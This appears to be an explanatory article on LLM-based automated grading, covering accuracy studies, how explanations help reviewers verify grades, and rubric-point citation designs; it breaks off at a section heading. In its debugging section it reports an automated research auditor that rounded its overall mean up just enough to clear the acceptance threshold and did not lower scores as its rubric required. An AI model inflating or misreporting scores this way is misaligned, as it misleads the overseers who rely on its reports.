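# Showing why an automated grader gave a score: rubric-matched explanations and whether reviewers read them

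## Automated grades, and what an explanation of one can do for a reviewer

An automated grader scores a piece of work. Today it is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. It reads the work together with a marking scheme and returns a score, often with an explanation. Schools and universities use such graders on student answers, and AI developers use them on the output of other AI systems. In both settings, a human reviewer can often accept or change the grade, and the explanation is meant to help them decide.

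For example, a four-mark biology question might ask why a plant kept in the dark loses dry mass. The mark scheme gives one mark for each of these statements: photosynthesis stops, respiration continues, respiration uses up stored sugar or starch, and the carbon leaves the plant as carbon dioxide. A student writes, "It can't photosynthesise in the dark but it still respires, so the sugar gets used up and goes off as gas." The model grades this 3 out of 4. A teacher with a hundred more scripts to review has a few seconds to accept the 3 or change it.

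A score of 3 with no explanation gives a reviewer little to work with. She can trust it or mark the answer herself, in which case the model has saved her no work. If the screen also shows that the answer lost the mark for carbon dioxide, next to the words "goes off as gas", she knows she has to decide whether that phrase earns the mark, and she has time to do so.

AI developers usually call an automated grader an LLM judge. Researchers use judges to compare models and to train them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method for tasks without an answer key, in which a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion in a marking scheme, and the points for the criteria it meets add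 up to the reward. A wrong verdict during training pushes the model towards the wrong behaviour. There are too many verdicts for anyone to read them all, so people check samples. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) reports a hand check of 272 judge verdicts, a random fifth of those from the evaluation of Brain Researcher, an AI platform that analyses brain scans. The check confirmed 261 of them.

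A rubric is a written marking scheme, and a rubric point is one requirement in it with its own score, like the carbon dioxide mark. Analytic scoring means scoring each point separately and adding up the results. Holistic scoring is a single judgement of the whole piece. Many schemes fall between the two, describing several levels of quality from which the marker picks the best fit. A rationale is text in which the grader gives reasons for a score. A rubric-point citation puts the verdict on one rubric point next to the exact passage that supposedly justifies it. A holistic grade can come with a rationale, but it has no parts for a reviewer to check one at a time.

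### How accurate the grades are

Estonia plans to start running its school-leaving exams on computers in 2027. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could help mark the essays. Humans would still have to oversee the marking, because the European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. The study used trial essays from 2024, 781 from the 9th grade and 764 from the 12th, each marked by two human assessors. The rubric has nine criteria, from argumentation to punctuation, each scored 0 to 3, for a maximum of 27. The models were given one criterion at a time, in nine runs per essay, and no marked examples.

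| Model | Grade | Average bias | Mean error | Totals in human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9th | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 9th | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9th | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 9th | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| o4-mini | 9th | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 12th | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12th | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |

Bias is the average of the model's score minus the human score, and mean error is the average size of that difference, ignoring direction. The row for o4-mini, an OpenAI model, shows a bias of zero but a mean error of 2.68 marks. If one student gets three marks too many and another gets three too few, the errors cancel out in the bias, so a school that looked only at the class average would miss both.

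The results in the last column are worse than they look, because the human range is wide. It runs from the sum of the lower of the two human scores on each criterion to the sum of the higher ones. Even so, o4-mini gave about 250 of the 781 essays a total outside that range, which no combination of the two assessors' scores could produce. The paper's conclusion describes the models as "always staying within the human score range", which its table contradicts.

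Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, using a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students, again with two human markers per script. Their best configuration, which used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the mean of the two human marks by an average of 1.64 marks out of 35, while the humans differed from each other by 2.61. They note that this comparison slightly favors the model, because the mean of two marks is steadier than either one. In a fairer comparison, against each human separately, the model still differed by about half a mark less than the humans did from each other.

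On other exams, automated grades agree less closely with human grades. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) graded 28 discrete mathematics scripts with six recent model configurations, and the highest correlation with the human totals was 0.58. Classroom results vary just as widely. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) cites a pilot with 191 students that found no significant correlation between AI and human scores, and evaluations over several courses that found a high one.

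Even the best of these figures is an average over a cohort, but the teacher is judging a single script. An error of 1.64 marks could mean that most grades are nearly right and a few are badly wrong, and the average doesn't show which ones are badly wrong.

Asking a second model does not solve this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three LLM judges re-graded 84 cases that another automated judge had got wrong with high confidence. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if their mistakes were independent. One possible explanation in the paper is that the criterion's wording points clearly to one answer and the human label differs from it, so the models all give the same answer. Whatever the cause, agreement among models is weak evidence that a grade is right, so a person still has to check it.

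### Three uses of an explanation

An explanation can help a reviewer check one grade, help the people who run the grader find faults that recur across many grades, and tell the graded person why they got their score. Designers often use one block of text for all three purposes, though each reader needs different content.

For the plant answer, the teacher needs to see the fourth rubric point and the words "goes off as gas". Almost anything more slows her down, and reviewers may not read it.

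The person who maintains the grader learns little from one script. They would want to see every answer in which a student wrote "gas" without naming it, along with the grader's verdicts and stated reasons. The stated reasons also have to be faithful, meaning they are the ones that produced the score. If the grader withheld the mark because the answer was short, rewording the carbon dioxide point won't help.

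The student, unlike the teacher, needs to be told that "gas" was too vague and that "carbon dioxide" would have earned the mark, perhaps with a line on why the carbon matters.

Sapkota and Murshed keep these purposes apart in the workflow they propose. The instructor gets a rationale for each criterion and can approve, revise or reject the grade. A separate audit step compares answers across students and flags inconsistent treatment, and students get their own feedback. In the Estonian study, the models wrote a short explanation with every score, but the researchers wanted it for debugging and never tested it with assessors. Text collected for one of these purposes may well be poor for another, so designers have to start with who will read the display.

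### When an explanation improves a decision

Fok and Weld (2023) make a well-developed argument in *In Search of Verifiability* that most explanations do not help reviewers check single grades. They wanted to know why experiments on AI explanations kept producing disappointing results.

They start from the goal that a person and a model together should do better than either would alone. If the model only gives an answer, a person who always follows it does exactly as well as the model, and a person who always ignores it does as well as they would alone. Experience of where the model tends to fail may help somewhat. But to do better on the case at hand, the person has to find out whether this particular answer is right, with less effort than solving the problem from scratch. So an explanation improves the decision only as far as it makes that check easy. Verifiability is how easily a reviewer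 can use the explanation to find out whether the score is right.

Their main example is a maze. A model is asked whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and it answers "yes". That answer alone is no use to someone who has not solved the maze, but if the path is drawn in, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

If the grader is right with probability *a* and the reviewer, working alone, with probability *h*, then perfect checking would make the pair right with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*, because she would keep every right grade and re-mark the others herself. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 80% of the time and a model that is right only 10% of the time. The pair reaches 82%, so even a terrible model helps a little if its answers are easy to check. A grader at 90% and a teacher at 80% would reach 98%. This assumes that the teacher is as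 accurate on the scripts the grader gets wrong as on all the others, which is optimistic. When Habibullah and colleagues trained small models on human marks, the remaining errors tended to be on students whose two human markers had also disagreed.

Fok and Weld argue that most explanations, unlike the path through the maze, don't let a reader check the answer, because they describe only how the model reached it. In one of their examples, a model calls a film review positive and highlights the words that influenced it most, all of them praise from the opening lines. The highlights look sensible, but the review goes on to call the film terrible, and a reader who looks only at the highlights will miss that. This "plausible but wrong" case has an opposite, in which the answer is right but the explanation is bad. The reader may then reject a correct answer, and even one who doesn't still has to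 solve the problem, so the explanation saves no time. Highlights can still let a reader check an answer, for example when the question is where Einstein was born and the model highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace.

The evidence is a table of 29 entries from published experiments. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the model's answer, and in all five the person and model together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. Of these, 21 showed no such gain, and in the remaining three people also achieved it with just the model's answer and its confidence. This pattern may look cleaner than it is, because Fok and Weld sorted the entries themselves after the outcomes had been published. The five successes also come from mazes, trivia and other question answering, none of which resembles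 marking an essay.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. They showed 19 undergraduates a language model's answers to competition-style mathematics problems, half of them with the model's justification, and asked whether each answer was right. The students judged 83.6% correctly without the justification and 80.9% with it. With 152 judgements in each condition, that is a difference of about four, which is hardly proof that justifications did harm, but there was no sign that they helped. The team then ran larger tests with LLMs as raters, though the LLMs' judgements matched those of the human raters only moderately well. Justifications from more accurate models were no easier to check. Adding outside information to a justification had a consistent effect, but rewriting it in a tidier style did not. The added information was a note of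 where other attempts at the same problem disagreed, for mathematics, or a fact-check of the individual claims, for factual questions. This fits Fok and Weld, because only the added information gave the rater something new to check against.

An explanation that does not help with checking can also do damage. *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance in the usual way, as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. For grading, it is more useful to count only the cases where a reviewer accepts a wrong grade but would have graded correctly alone, because the grader has done no harm if she would have made the same mistake unaided. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large controlled experiment in which explanations by themselves made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Fok and Weld caution that accepting a wrong answer is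 not always blameworthy, since someone who is right 60% of the time has a sound policy in deferring to a system that is almost never wrong, even when the system errs.

A path drawn through the maze can prove that there is a way out, but a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, a quoted passage can confirm a mark that the grader awarded, but no quotation can show that something is missing from an answer, so the teacher may have to read the whole answer to check a withheld mark.

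Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. They conjecture that drawing the path to the chosen exit would not help much, but that drawing the shortest path to each of the three would. Scoring a criterion from 0 to 3 also requires comparing options. Reasons for giving an essay a 2 don't show whether it deserves a 3, unless the display also shows what a 3 would have required.

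### When the rubric point is a matter of judgement

A maze has a right answer, but it is unclear what it would mean to verify a score for whether an essay's title is "captivating", one of the criteria in the Estonian rubric. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from research on group problem solving between intellective tasks, such as a mathematical puzzle, where a member who has the answer can demonstrate it to the rest, and judgemental tasks, where no answer can be demonstrated and the group can only reach agreement. If essay marking is wholly judgemental, their theory predicts that explanations will not help a reviewer.

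Research on human examiners suggests that marks differ both because examiners make errors and because some answers can legitimately receive more than one mark. For *A study of hard-to-mark responses* (2018), Morin, Black and colleagues had experienced examiners in England mark and review scripts that schools had sent back for a second look, then asked them why their marks differed. The reasons fell into four classes. Two are errors, in which the marker did not follow the procedure (for instance, by misapplying the mark scheme) or was not paying attention. In the other two, more than one mark is legitimate, because either the answer's meaning is unclear (inferential uncertainty) or the scheme is not precise enough to decide between two views of quality (definitional uncertainty). Most of the 64 biology answers they discussed involved inferential uncertainty, and most of the 56 English language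 answers involved definitional uncertainty. Of the biology answers, 21 also involved a clear misapplication of the scheme. These scripts were unusually difficult, so the proportions will not hold for ordinary ones, but errors and legitimate differences evidently occur together, sometimes in the same answer.

*GCE Guidance on considering Marking Errors on a review or appeal* (2016), from England's exam regulator, Ofqual, sets out how a reviewer should check a mark. The reviewer first looks for administrative errors, such as an answer that nobody marked. If the mark for a task can only be right or wrong, the reviewer corrects a wrong one. If the task calls for academic judgement, the reviewer corrects any error that doesn't involve judgement, then asks whether the judgement was unreasonable. If it was not, the mark stands, even if the reviewer would have given a different one. The approach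 is still in use. Ofqual's *Background information for reviews of marking and moderation* (2025) describes reviewers checking the summer 2025 papers task by task for marking errors.

This lets a reviewer verify a grade even where no single mark is right, by checking whether a competent marker could have given it. One teacher will accept "goes off as gas" for the carbon dioxide mark because the student plainly means carbon dioxide, while another will reject it because the scheme requires the name. Both are reasonable, so under Ofqual's rule the 3 stands. If the grader had instead withheld the mark because the answer never mentions leaves, it would have made an error, since leaves aren't in the scheme. When a display puts the reason beside the rubric point, the reviewer can see that error at once.

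LLM judges do make this sort of error. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) records a case in which Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer for not explicitly calling a software filter a necessary mitigation. The answer described the right filter, and the rubric did not require that explicit statement. In other cases, judges passed answers that lacked fields the rubric required.

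Ofqual's rule only partly applies to automated grades, however. It exists partly so that students who ask for a review don't gain an unfair advantage over those who don't. A teacher who reviews every grade before release doesn't have that reason to defer to the automated grader, and may simply prefer her own reading. The rule also can't catch a consistent bias. On the 12th-grade essays, GPT-4.1 scored 4.68 marks too high on average, or about half a mark on each of nine criteria. Many of those scores would seem reasonable individually, so checking grades one at a time, with or without an explanation, is not a reliable way to find the bias.

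### What is left for explanations that serve to debug the grader

Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions. They expect explanations to be more useful for debugging and audit, and recent grading studies partly support this.

Habibullah and colleagues began their grading prompt with a preamble that told the model to be a harsh teaching assistant, to award the minimum defensible score, and never to give partial credit for code that does not run correctly. An instructor might well write something similar. With the preamble, 14 of 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) were off by at least 8 marks out of 35, and three of them gave almost every student zero. The rationales gave a clue to what had gone wrong, which the size of the error did not. In two runs that the team annotated by hand, 20% and 43% of the answers with a score of 0 had a rationale that itemised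 partial credit, so the model was applying the rubric in its rationale but following the preamble when it set the score.

An explanation that contradicts its verdict is a fault whether or not it reflects how the model reached that verdict. Such contradictions are also easy to search for. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes instructions for a second model that reads each explanation and decides whether it supports the verdict on the same rubric item. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) found a similar gap in an automated auditor of research. For one kind of planted flaw, the auditor called the problem critical in 22 of 23 cases but did not lower the score to the level the rubric prescribes. In 17 of 23 audits, the auditor also rounded the overall mean up just enough to clear the threshold for acceptance. The paper proposes that the model produce only findings and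 that a fixed rule compute the score from them.

Explanations can also show that a grader is worse than its verdicts suggest. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), language models looked for bugs in hardware designs. Of their 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts, 94% named the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B, which labelled 74% of the buggy designs as buggy, explained only 41% of them correctly. It rejected so much code that it was bound to label many buggy designs correctly. Right verdicts with wrong reasons are especially useful evidence for someone choosing a grader, though they are a nuisance for a reviewer with one design to judge.

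Other faults can't be detected from any single explanation. Zhou, Wang and Li (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, found that when a model grades many submissions in one continuous conversation, its standard drifts away from that of human experts. Each explanation may still seem consistent with the rubric, and the drift shows only when someone compares scores from early and late in the session. Faithfulness matters most when a developer wants to act on a stated reason, for example by rewriting a rubric point that the grader keeps citing. The rewrite helps only if that point affected the scores. Because models can give reasons that didn't influence the result, the developer needs to run experiments on the grader to find out.

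## Tying each rubric point to a quoted passage

When a grader quotes a passage for each rubric point, a reviewer can often confirm a mark by reading a single line. Of the explanations a grader can give, this one is the most like the path drawn through Fok and Weld's maze. A language model supplies the verdicts and quotations, and ordinary software checks the quotations and adds up the marks.

### From rubric to score

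Whoever sets up the grader first splits the rubric into points that a marker can judge separately, with a yes-or-no answer where possible. "Explains that respiration continues and uses up starch" should become two points, because a student can earn one without the other. In *SoK*, a review of research on grading law exams, Nagl (2026) reports that yes-or-no verdicts produce higher agreement than finer scales, but that splitting a rubric into ever smaller points does not always help. Coarse labels raise agreement partly because they record less information.

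The model then returns a verdict on each point with an exact quotation. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) gives its models detailed instructions, in German, for this step. They must separate the evidence visible in the text from their verdict. They should accept synonyms, common abbreviations and obvious typos, but not rhetorical questions or ideas that the student mentions only to reject. In doubtful cases they should take the stricter reading, so the grader awards fewer undeserved marks but withholds more deserved ones.

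Next, software searches for the quotation in the student's answer. The search should ignore differences in spacing, capitalization and quotation marks, or it will reject accurate quotations. It should cover only the student's own text, since a model can copy a phrase from the question or the rubric. The quotation also needs a minimum length, because a phrase as short as "the plant" will appear in many biology answers.

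Code then adds up the marks. Nagl recommends this because language models make mistakes when adding. It also ensures that the total matches the points, which it did not when the research auditor described earlier rounded its mean up to the acceptance threshold. Some graders still leave the sum to the model. For example, the prompt in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) has the model select one item from each rubric category and add up their values.

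If the student did not address a point, there is no passage to quote, and the software needs a way to record that. Nagl distinguishes four outcomes: not met, not applicable, uncertain and check failed. If the text search fails, the error is in the grading, so the student should not lose the mark. The software can run the model again or pass the point to the reviewer.

A rubric needs a rule for scoring points marked "not applicable". Nagl gives the example of a law exam with a four-point question and a six-point question, where a student's defensible answer to the first makes the second irrelevant. Marking her out of ten penalises a legitimate answer, while marking her out of four gives her full marks for less work. Nagl leaves the choice of rule to the examiner.

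### One answer, four citations

Suppose another student answers the question about the plant in the dark: "There's no light so photosynthesis stops. The plant still has to release energy from food to stay alive, and that eats into the starch it saved up. Leaves take in carbon dioxide through tiny holes." The grader gives this answer three marks out of four.

| Rubric point | Grader's verdict | Quotation shown | Text search | Teacher's verdict |
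|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photosynthesis stops | Met | "photosynthesis stops" | Found | Met |
| Respiration continues | Not met | None | Nothing to search for | Met: releasing energy from food is respiration |
| Respiration uses up stored sugar or starch | Met | "respiration uses up its starch stores" | Not found | Met: "eats into the starch it saved up" |
| The carbon leaves as carbon dioxide | Met | "Leaves take in carbon dioxide" | Found | Not met: the gas is going in |

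The teacher's total is also three. A study that compared only totals would count this grade as correct, although two of the four verdicts are wrong and another is based on words the student never wrote.

Software catches only the invented quotation, and in that row the student earned the mark. If the program had deducted the mark, the grade would have been less accurate.

The carbon dioxide quotation passes the search because the words are in the answer. As Nagl notes, a quotation shows the passage but not that the criterion is met, so a person has to compare the passage with the criterion. The display should include the whole sentence around the quotation, because a model can quote only "photosynthesis continues" from "it is wrong to think that photosynthesis continues".

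The missed paraphrase takes the teacher longest to find because there is no quotation to check. A short answer like this one takes seconds to reread, but an essay might have to be marked again in full. A partial remedy is to show the passage that comes closest to earning the mark. The tool in Lu, Mahesh and colleagues' *Exploring LLM-Generated Feedback for Economics Essays* (2025) picks out the sentences most relevant to each point before judging it, whether or not they satisfy it. In the plant example, the teacher would see "release energy from food" next to the verdict "not met" and could overturn it. This doesn't help if the model fails to pick out the passage.

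A single quotation also cannot prove that a text meets a requirement covering all of it, though it can prove a violation. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, an AI-written research report had to keep all its information within 2019–2023, so any older item would violate the requirement. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed the report based on its stated period and missed the older evidence inside it.

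Software can take over some other routine checks, such as whether every point has exactly one verdict. Sapkota and Murshed give instructors a checklist that includes whether the score stays within the rubric's maximum marks and whether the rationale cites the student's actual reasoning. Code can check the marks, and it can at least confirm that the student wrote the cited words.

### AutoSCORE: extracting the evidence first

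*AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) divides grading between two calls to a language model. The first call finds the parts of the answer that matter to the rubric and enters them in a fixed form. The second reads the form, the rubric and the original answer, and gives the score.

Wang and colleagues designed their forms by hand. One of their questions asks students to draw a conclusion from an experiment on stretching plastics and suggest ways to improve the experiment. A valid conclusion earns 3 marks with two improvements and 2 marks with one. The form for this question therefore has a yes-or-no field for the conclusion, lists of the improvements, and a count for each list.

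In their example, a student concludes that sample B stretched most and suggests stating the type of plastic and the weight on each clamp. The form lists only the weight, and the score is 2. A teacher who saw the form beside the answer could notice that the type of plastic is missing and decide whether it deserved the third mark. The form also changes the student's "stating" to "indicate", so an exact text search would fail. To cite a passage for each rubric point, a developer would have to make the form quote the student's exact words and use code to convert the counts into a score.

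Wang and colleagues tested the method on 6,656 answers and essays by school students. The table shows how well two of their three models agreed with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It penalises large differences more than small ones.

| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, AutoSCORE | Llama 3.1 70B, direct | Llama 3.1 70B, AutoSCORE |
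|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.701 | 0.717 | 0.533 | 0.504 |
| Biology | 0.681 | 0.743 | 0.704 | 0.660 |
| English | 0.540 | 0.629 | 0.422 | 0.490 |
| Essays | 0.251 | 0.344 | 0.428 | 0.575 |

Across the three models and four tasks, agreement rose in nine of twelve cases. It rose for every model on the English answers and the essays, whose rubrics have the most components. In biology, where the marker mostly counts correct elements, agreement fell for two of the three models. Wang and colleagues suggest that extraction errors may outweigh the benefit of extraction on such simple tasks. Kappa can also rise without an increase in exact matches. On the essays, GPT-4o matched the human score slightly less often with AutoSCORE than without it (26.9% against 28.0%), although the paper's text reports a rise.

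To check the forms, two people annotated 258 science answers and 370 biology answers. The model was right about the science conclusion 90% of the time, but its count of design improvements was exactly right only 72% of the time. Wang and colleagues call the forms dependable, but a reviewer would need to correct more than a quarter of the improvement counts.

In addition to using evidence from the text, *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) fixes one interpretation of the rubric before grading and adjusts the model's scores afterwards to match how humans use the scale. Agreement with human scores improved in most settings on four benchmarks. The paper leaves open how to supply evidence for criteria that depend on holistic or implicit properties of a text.

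### Autorubric: a verdict and a reason for each criterion

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software that judges each criterion in a separate call, so that a good impression on one criterion is less likely to affect the next. Each call returns a verdict (met, unmet or cannot assess) and a required explanation of one or two sentences that cites evidence. A designer who wants to find the cited passage by text search would add a field for the exact quotation. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that the explanations are after-the-fact rationalisations and may not show what led to the verdict.

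Code computes the score. If every criterion has a positive weight, the formula is:

score = (total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all criteria assessed)

Criteria with negative weights subtract from the numerator, and the code keeps the score between 0 and 1. The score also depends on how the code treats criteria the model could not assess. If a rubric has four equally weighted criteria, of which two are met, one is unmet and one could not be assessed, the score is 2/3 when the last is left out and 2/4 when it counts as zero. Rao and Callison-Burch normally left such criteria out in their benchmark runs. In an exam, this could raise a student's score for writing an illegible line.

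They tested the software on RiceChem, a collection of 1,240 student answers to four university chemistry questions, with 27 yes-or-no criteria in total. Gemini 3 Flash got 639 of 819 verdicts right (78.0%) on the held-out answers. When given five marked examples, it got 661 right (80.7%), although 32 verdicts that had been right became wrong. An older, much smaller model trained on this task by other researchers had reached 86.8%.

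At 80.7% accuracy per verdict, an answer graded on four rubric points would have all four verdicts right only about 42% of the time if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, which would leave more of the other answers free of errors, but teachers can still expect to find wrong verdicts regularly.

Separate verdicts also show the developer which criteria need work, which a single overall score would not. In 100 chatbot conversations that Rao and Callison-Burch generated and labelled, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the overly brief replies but only 14% of the wordy ones.

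### How reliably models judge single points

RuVerBench, the benchmark behind the case of the 2019–2023 report, is the largest test of single verdicts covered here. It contains 2,458 pairs, each made up of a requirement and a text produced by AI rather than by a student. The texts are research reports, averaging about 7,000 tokens (pieces of words), and logs of AI coding agents, averaging about 49,000. The researchers first removed about 6% of the requirements they had collected because these were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Two groups of people then labelled every pair independently and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the rest.

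RuVerBench scores a judge by averaging the percentages of satisfied and unsatisfied requirements it identifies correctly, so random guessing gives 50. Among 18 models tested in spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on research reports, with 94.7, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding logs, with 89.4. The two human groups averaged 94.5 and 90.5 against the final labels. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, scored 51.6 on the reports, close to chance.

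The judges erred mainly in two ways, as in the cases described earlier: they accepted partial evidence as fully meeting a requirement, or they added requirements that the rubric did not contain. The same model could lean either way, with GPT-5.4 strict on coding logs and more permissive on research reports.

Whether this remedy works also depends on the model. On coding logs, an instruction to accept a rubric point only when it was explicitly and completely satisfied raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A designer who borrows a strict prompt from another grader therefore has to test it again.

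Judging several rubric points in one call saves money because the model reads the text only once. On research reports, putting four rubric points in each call changed the six tested models' scores little, by between −1.9 and +0.8 points. On coding logs, GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points with two requirements per call and 35.4 with five, and every model scored lower with four or five. These figures are rough because the test used a fifth of the benchmark, and half of the coding-log score depends on perhaps 30 unsatisfied requirements. Short student answers are more like the reports than the logs, so batching may be safe for them, and a small trial would be enough to check.

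Running the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps only where the judge is usually right. Taking the majority of three calls raises accuracy from 70% to 78% where a single call is right 70% of the time, but lowers it from 30% to 22% where a single call is right 30% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B was more often wrong than right on about a fifth of the coding requirements, and with nine votes it got every one of those wrong. Reviewers should therefore not assume that a stable verdict is correct. *Rubricon* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini agreed with itself on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs, but this figure does not measure how many of those verdicts were right.

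How a designer specifies each rubric point can make a large difference. *ATLAS* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an AI assistant run by Meituan, a Chinese local-services company. The study compared four judge designs, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 41 checks, such as whether a recommended offer was still valid. It scored each design by F1, which combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds.

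| Judge design | What the model receives | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The task, a description of the input and the output format | 0.800 |
| Static rubric | The same, plus a fixed rubric generated automatically | 0.826 |
| Curated rubric | Condensed criteria and main exceptions, refined on past cases | 0.877 |
| Full ATLAS judge | Permitted evidence, full criteria and exceptions, and a stepwise review | 0.954 |

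In the full design, the judge has to extract the evidence, compare it with the criterion, and check the exceptions before giving a verdict. The largest gain over the direct design was on timeliness, where F1 rose from 0.691 to 0.961. The experiment does not isolate the effect of extracting the evidence, because the full design also has more detailed criteria and, for some checks, examples of near misses.

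The comparison may also overstate how well the full judge performs. Chen and colleagues refined its instructions on about 500 labelled cases per check, usually until F1 reached 0.90, and then tested it on 500 others. For checks on long logs, the labelled cases were ones on which three strong models all agreed, with human spot checks, so the hardest cases were probably excluded. Few teachers have 500 marked answers to a new question, but they can write down the exceptions they find while marking the first twenty answers.

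### Who writes the rubric

Giving a model the marking scheme usually improves its grading. Nagl cites a study of German law exams in which GPT-5's agreement with human graders rose from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law and from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law once it had both the marking scheme and a sample solution. The same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement.

Writing a good rubric takes time, and a model given the job may miss criteria that an expert would include. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to write rubrics for health questions that already had physician-written ones. Given only the question, the model missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of its own criteria matched none of theirs. These shares depend heavily on how close a match has to be. Under a looser threshold, the share of the model's criteria with no match fell to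 9%.

One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit. The physicians' rubric covers specific complications, including what she should do about a prolapsed umbilical cord or heavy bleeding. The model's rubric includes urgent transfer and a few warning signs but is otherwise general. It also assigns −5 points to the criterion "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", so under the paper's scoring rule an answer loses five points for avoiding bad advice. A person who read the draft would probably notice the error, but software that checks only quotations and totals would apply the penalty every time.

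Dhole and Agichtein got better rubrics when they first showed the model the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions. The share of missed criteria fell to 41%. The rank correlation between scores from the model's and the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55, which is still far too low to use them interchangeably. The improved rubrics were also more repetitive. Some gave points for advising transfer and deducted points for not advising it, so the same requirement counted twice.

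Other designs give the model a more definite standard to grade against. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) describes a system that drafts criteria from the syllabus and an official glossary of exam verbs such as "analyse" and "evaluate", partly so that different correct answers get equal credit. *Graph RAG for Automated Short Answer Grading with Feedback* (Xu and Corter, 2026) ties each score to individual facts that instructors selected, so a reviewer can trace both the standard and the evidence.

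Nagl would let a model draft the rubric if the examiner reviews and adopts it before grading starts. The draft should mark whether each criterion restates the sample solution, adds an alternative, or rests on an assumption the examiner has to confirm. If the examiner finds a fault during marking, they issue a new version and regrade earlier scripts on the changed criteria. Citations make such faults easier to find, because a teacher who keeps overturning the same point will suspect the rubric.

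### When comments follow the rubric too closely

Lu and colleagues tried their economics tool with five teaching assistants on an introductory university course. The assistants first graded essays as usual. Then, in 20 one-hour sessions, they gave their opinions of GPT-4o's comments on some of the same essays. Each comment appeared beside the highlighted sentences and showed the rubric point, the verdict and suggested feedback.

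The assistants found the comments rigid. Two noted that the model marked some students wrong for conveying the right idea without the rubric's wording. An essay can, for example, express a fall in demand by saying that the demand curve shifts left or that consumers are willing to pay less. The model also applied rubric points that did not fit. Students had to explain why third parties harmed by a market have no say in it, but this hardly needs explaining when the third parties are animals, as they were in some essays.

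Lu and colleagues suggest that the rubric define technical terms, list acceptable alternatives, state how deep an explanation must go, and name anything students must not do. For the plant question, that would mean adding "accept: releases energy from food" to the point about respiration. A "not applicable" verdict would solve the problem with the animals. Some strictness is also useful. One assistant accepted "alternatives" in place of "substitutes" in one session and deducted points for it in another, and several hoped the tool would make their grading more consistent.

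Fragmentation is harder to fix because it results from splitting the rubric. One student showed no understanding of how automation and labour are related. The model's comment was to mention that they are substitutes. Doing so might have earned the point without correcting the misunderstanding. The assistants often combined several rubric points into one comment and also commented on flow and clarity, which the rubric did not cover.

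A designer can keep the separate verdicts for checking and group them by concept on the screen, with room for one comment from the assistant on each group. The highlights are worth keeping either way. The assistants said the highlights made the model's mistakes easy to understand and correct, even without further explanation, though one worried about overlooking sentences that were not highlighted. These are the opinions of five people who had already graded the essays, and Lu and colleagues did not measure whether the highlights led to better grades or saved time.

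Adding up separate points can also miss an error that ruins the whole answer. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a model graded three AI-written legal judgments using the examination committee's own criteria and analysis. The model gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nagl advises examiners to define such errors in advance and set a deduction or a grade cap for them, though nobody has tested whether that would have caught the errors in these three judgments. He also suggests reserving up to a tenth of the marks for merits that no rubric point covers, and requiring examiners to give a written reason when they award those marks.

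## Written rationales: full reasoning, summaries, staged accounts and arguments on both sides

A quotation can show what a student wrote, but not why the grader marked it down. When the grader withholds a mark, or scores a criterion from 0 to 3, the reviewer also needs an argument for the score. Designers can present it in several formats. The few experiments that compare these formats are small, but they suggest that the format affects which mistakes reviewers make.

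### How a grader produces each format

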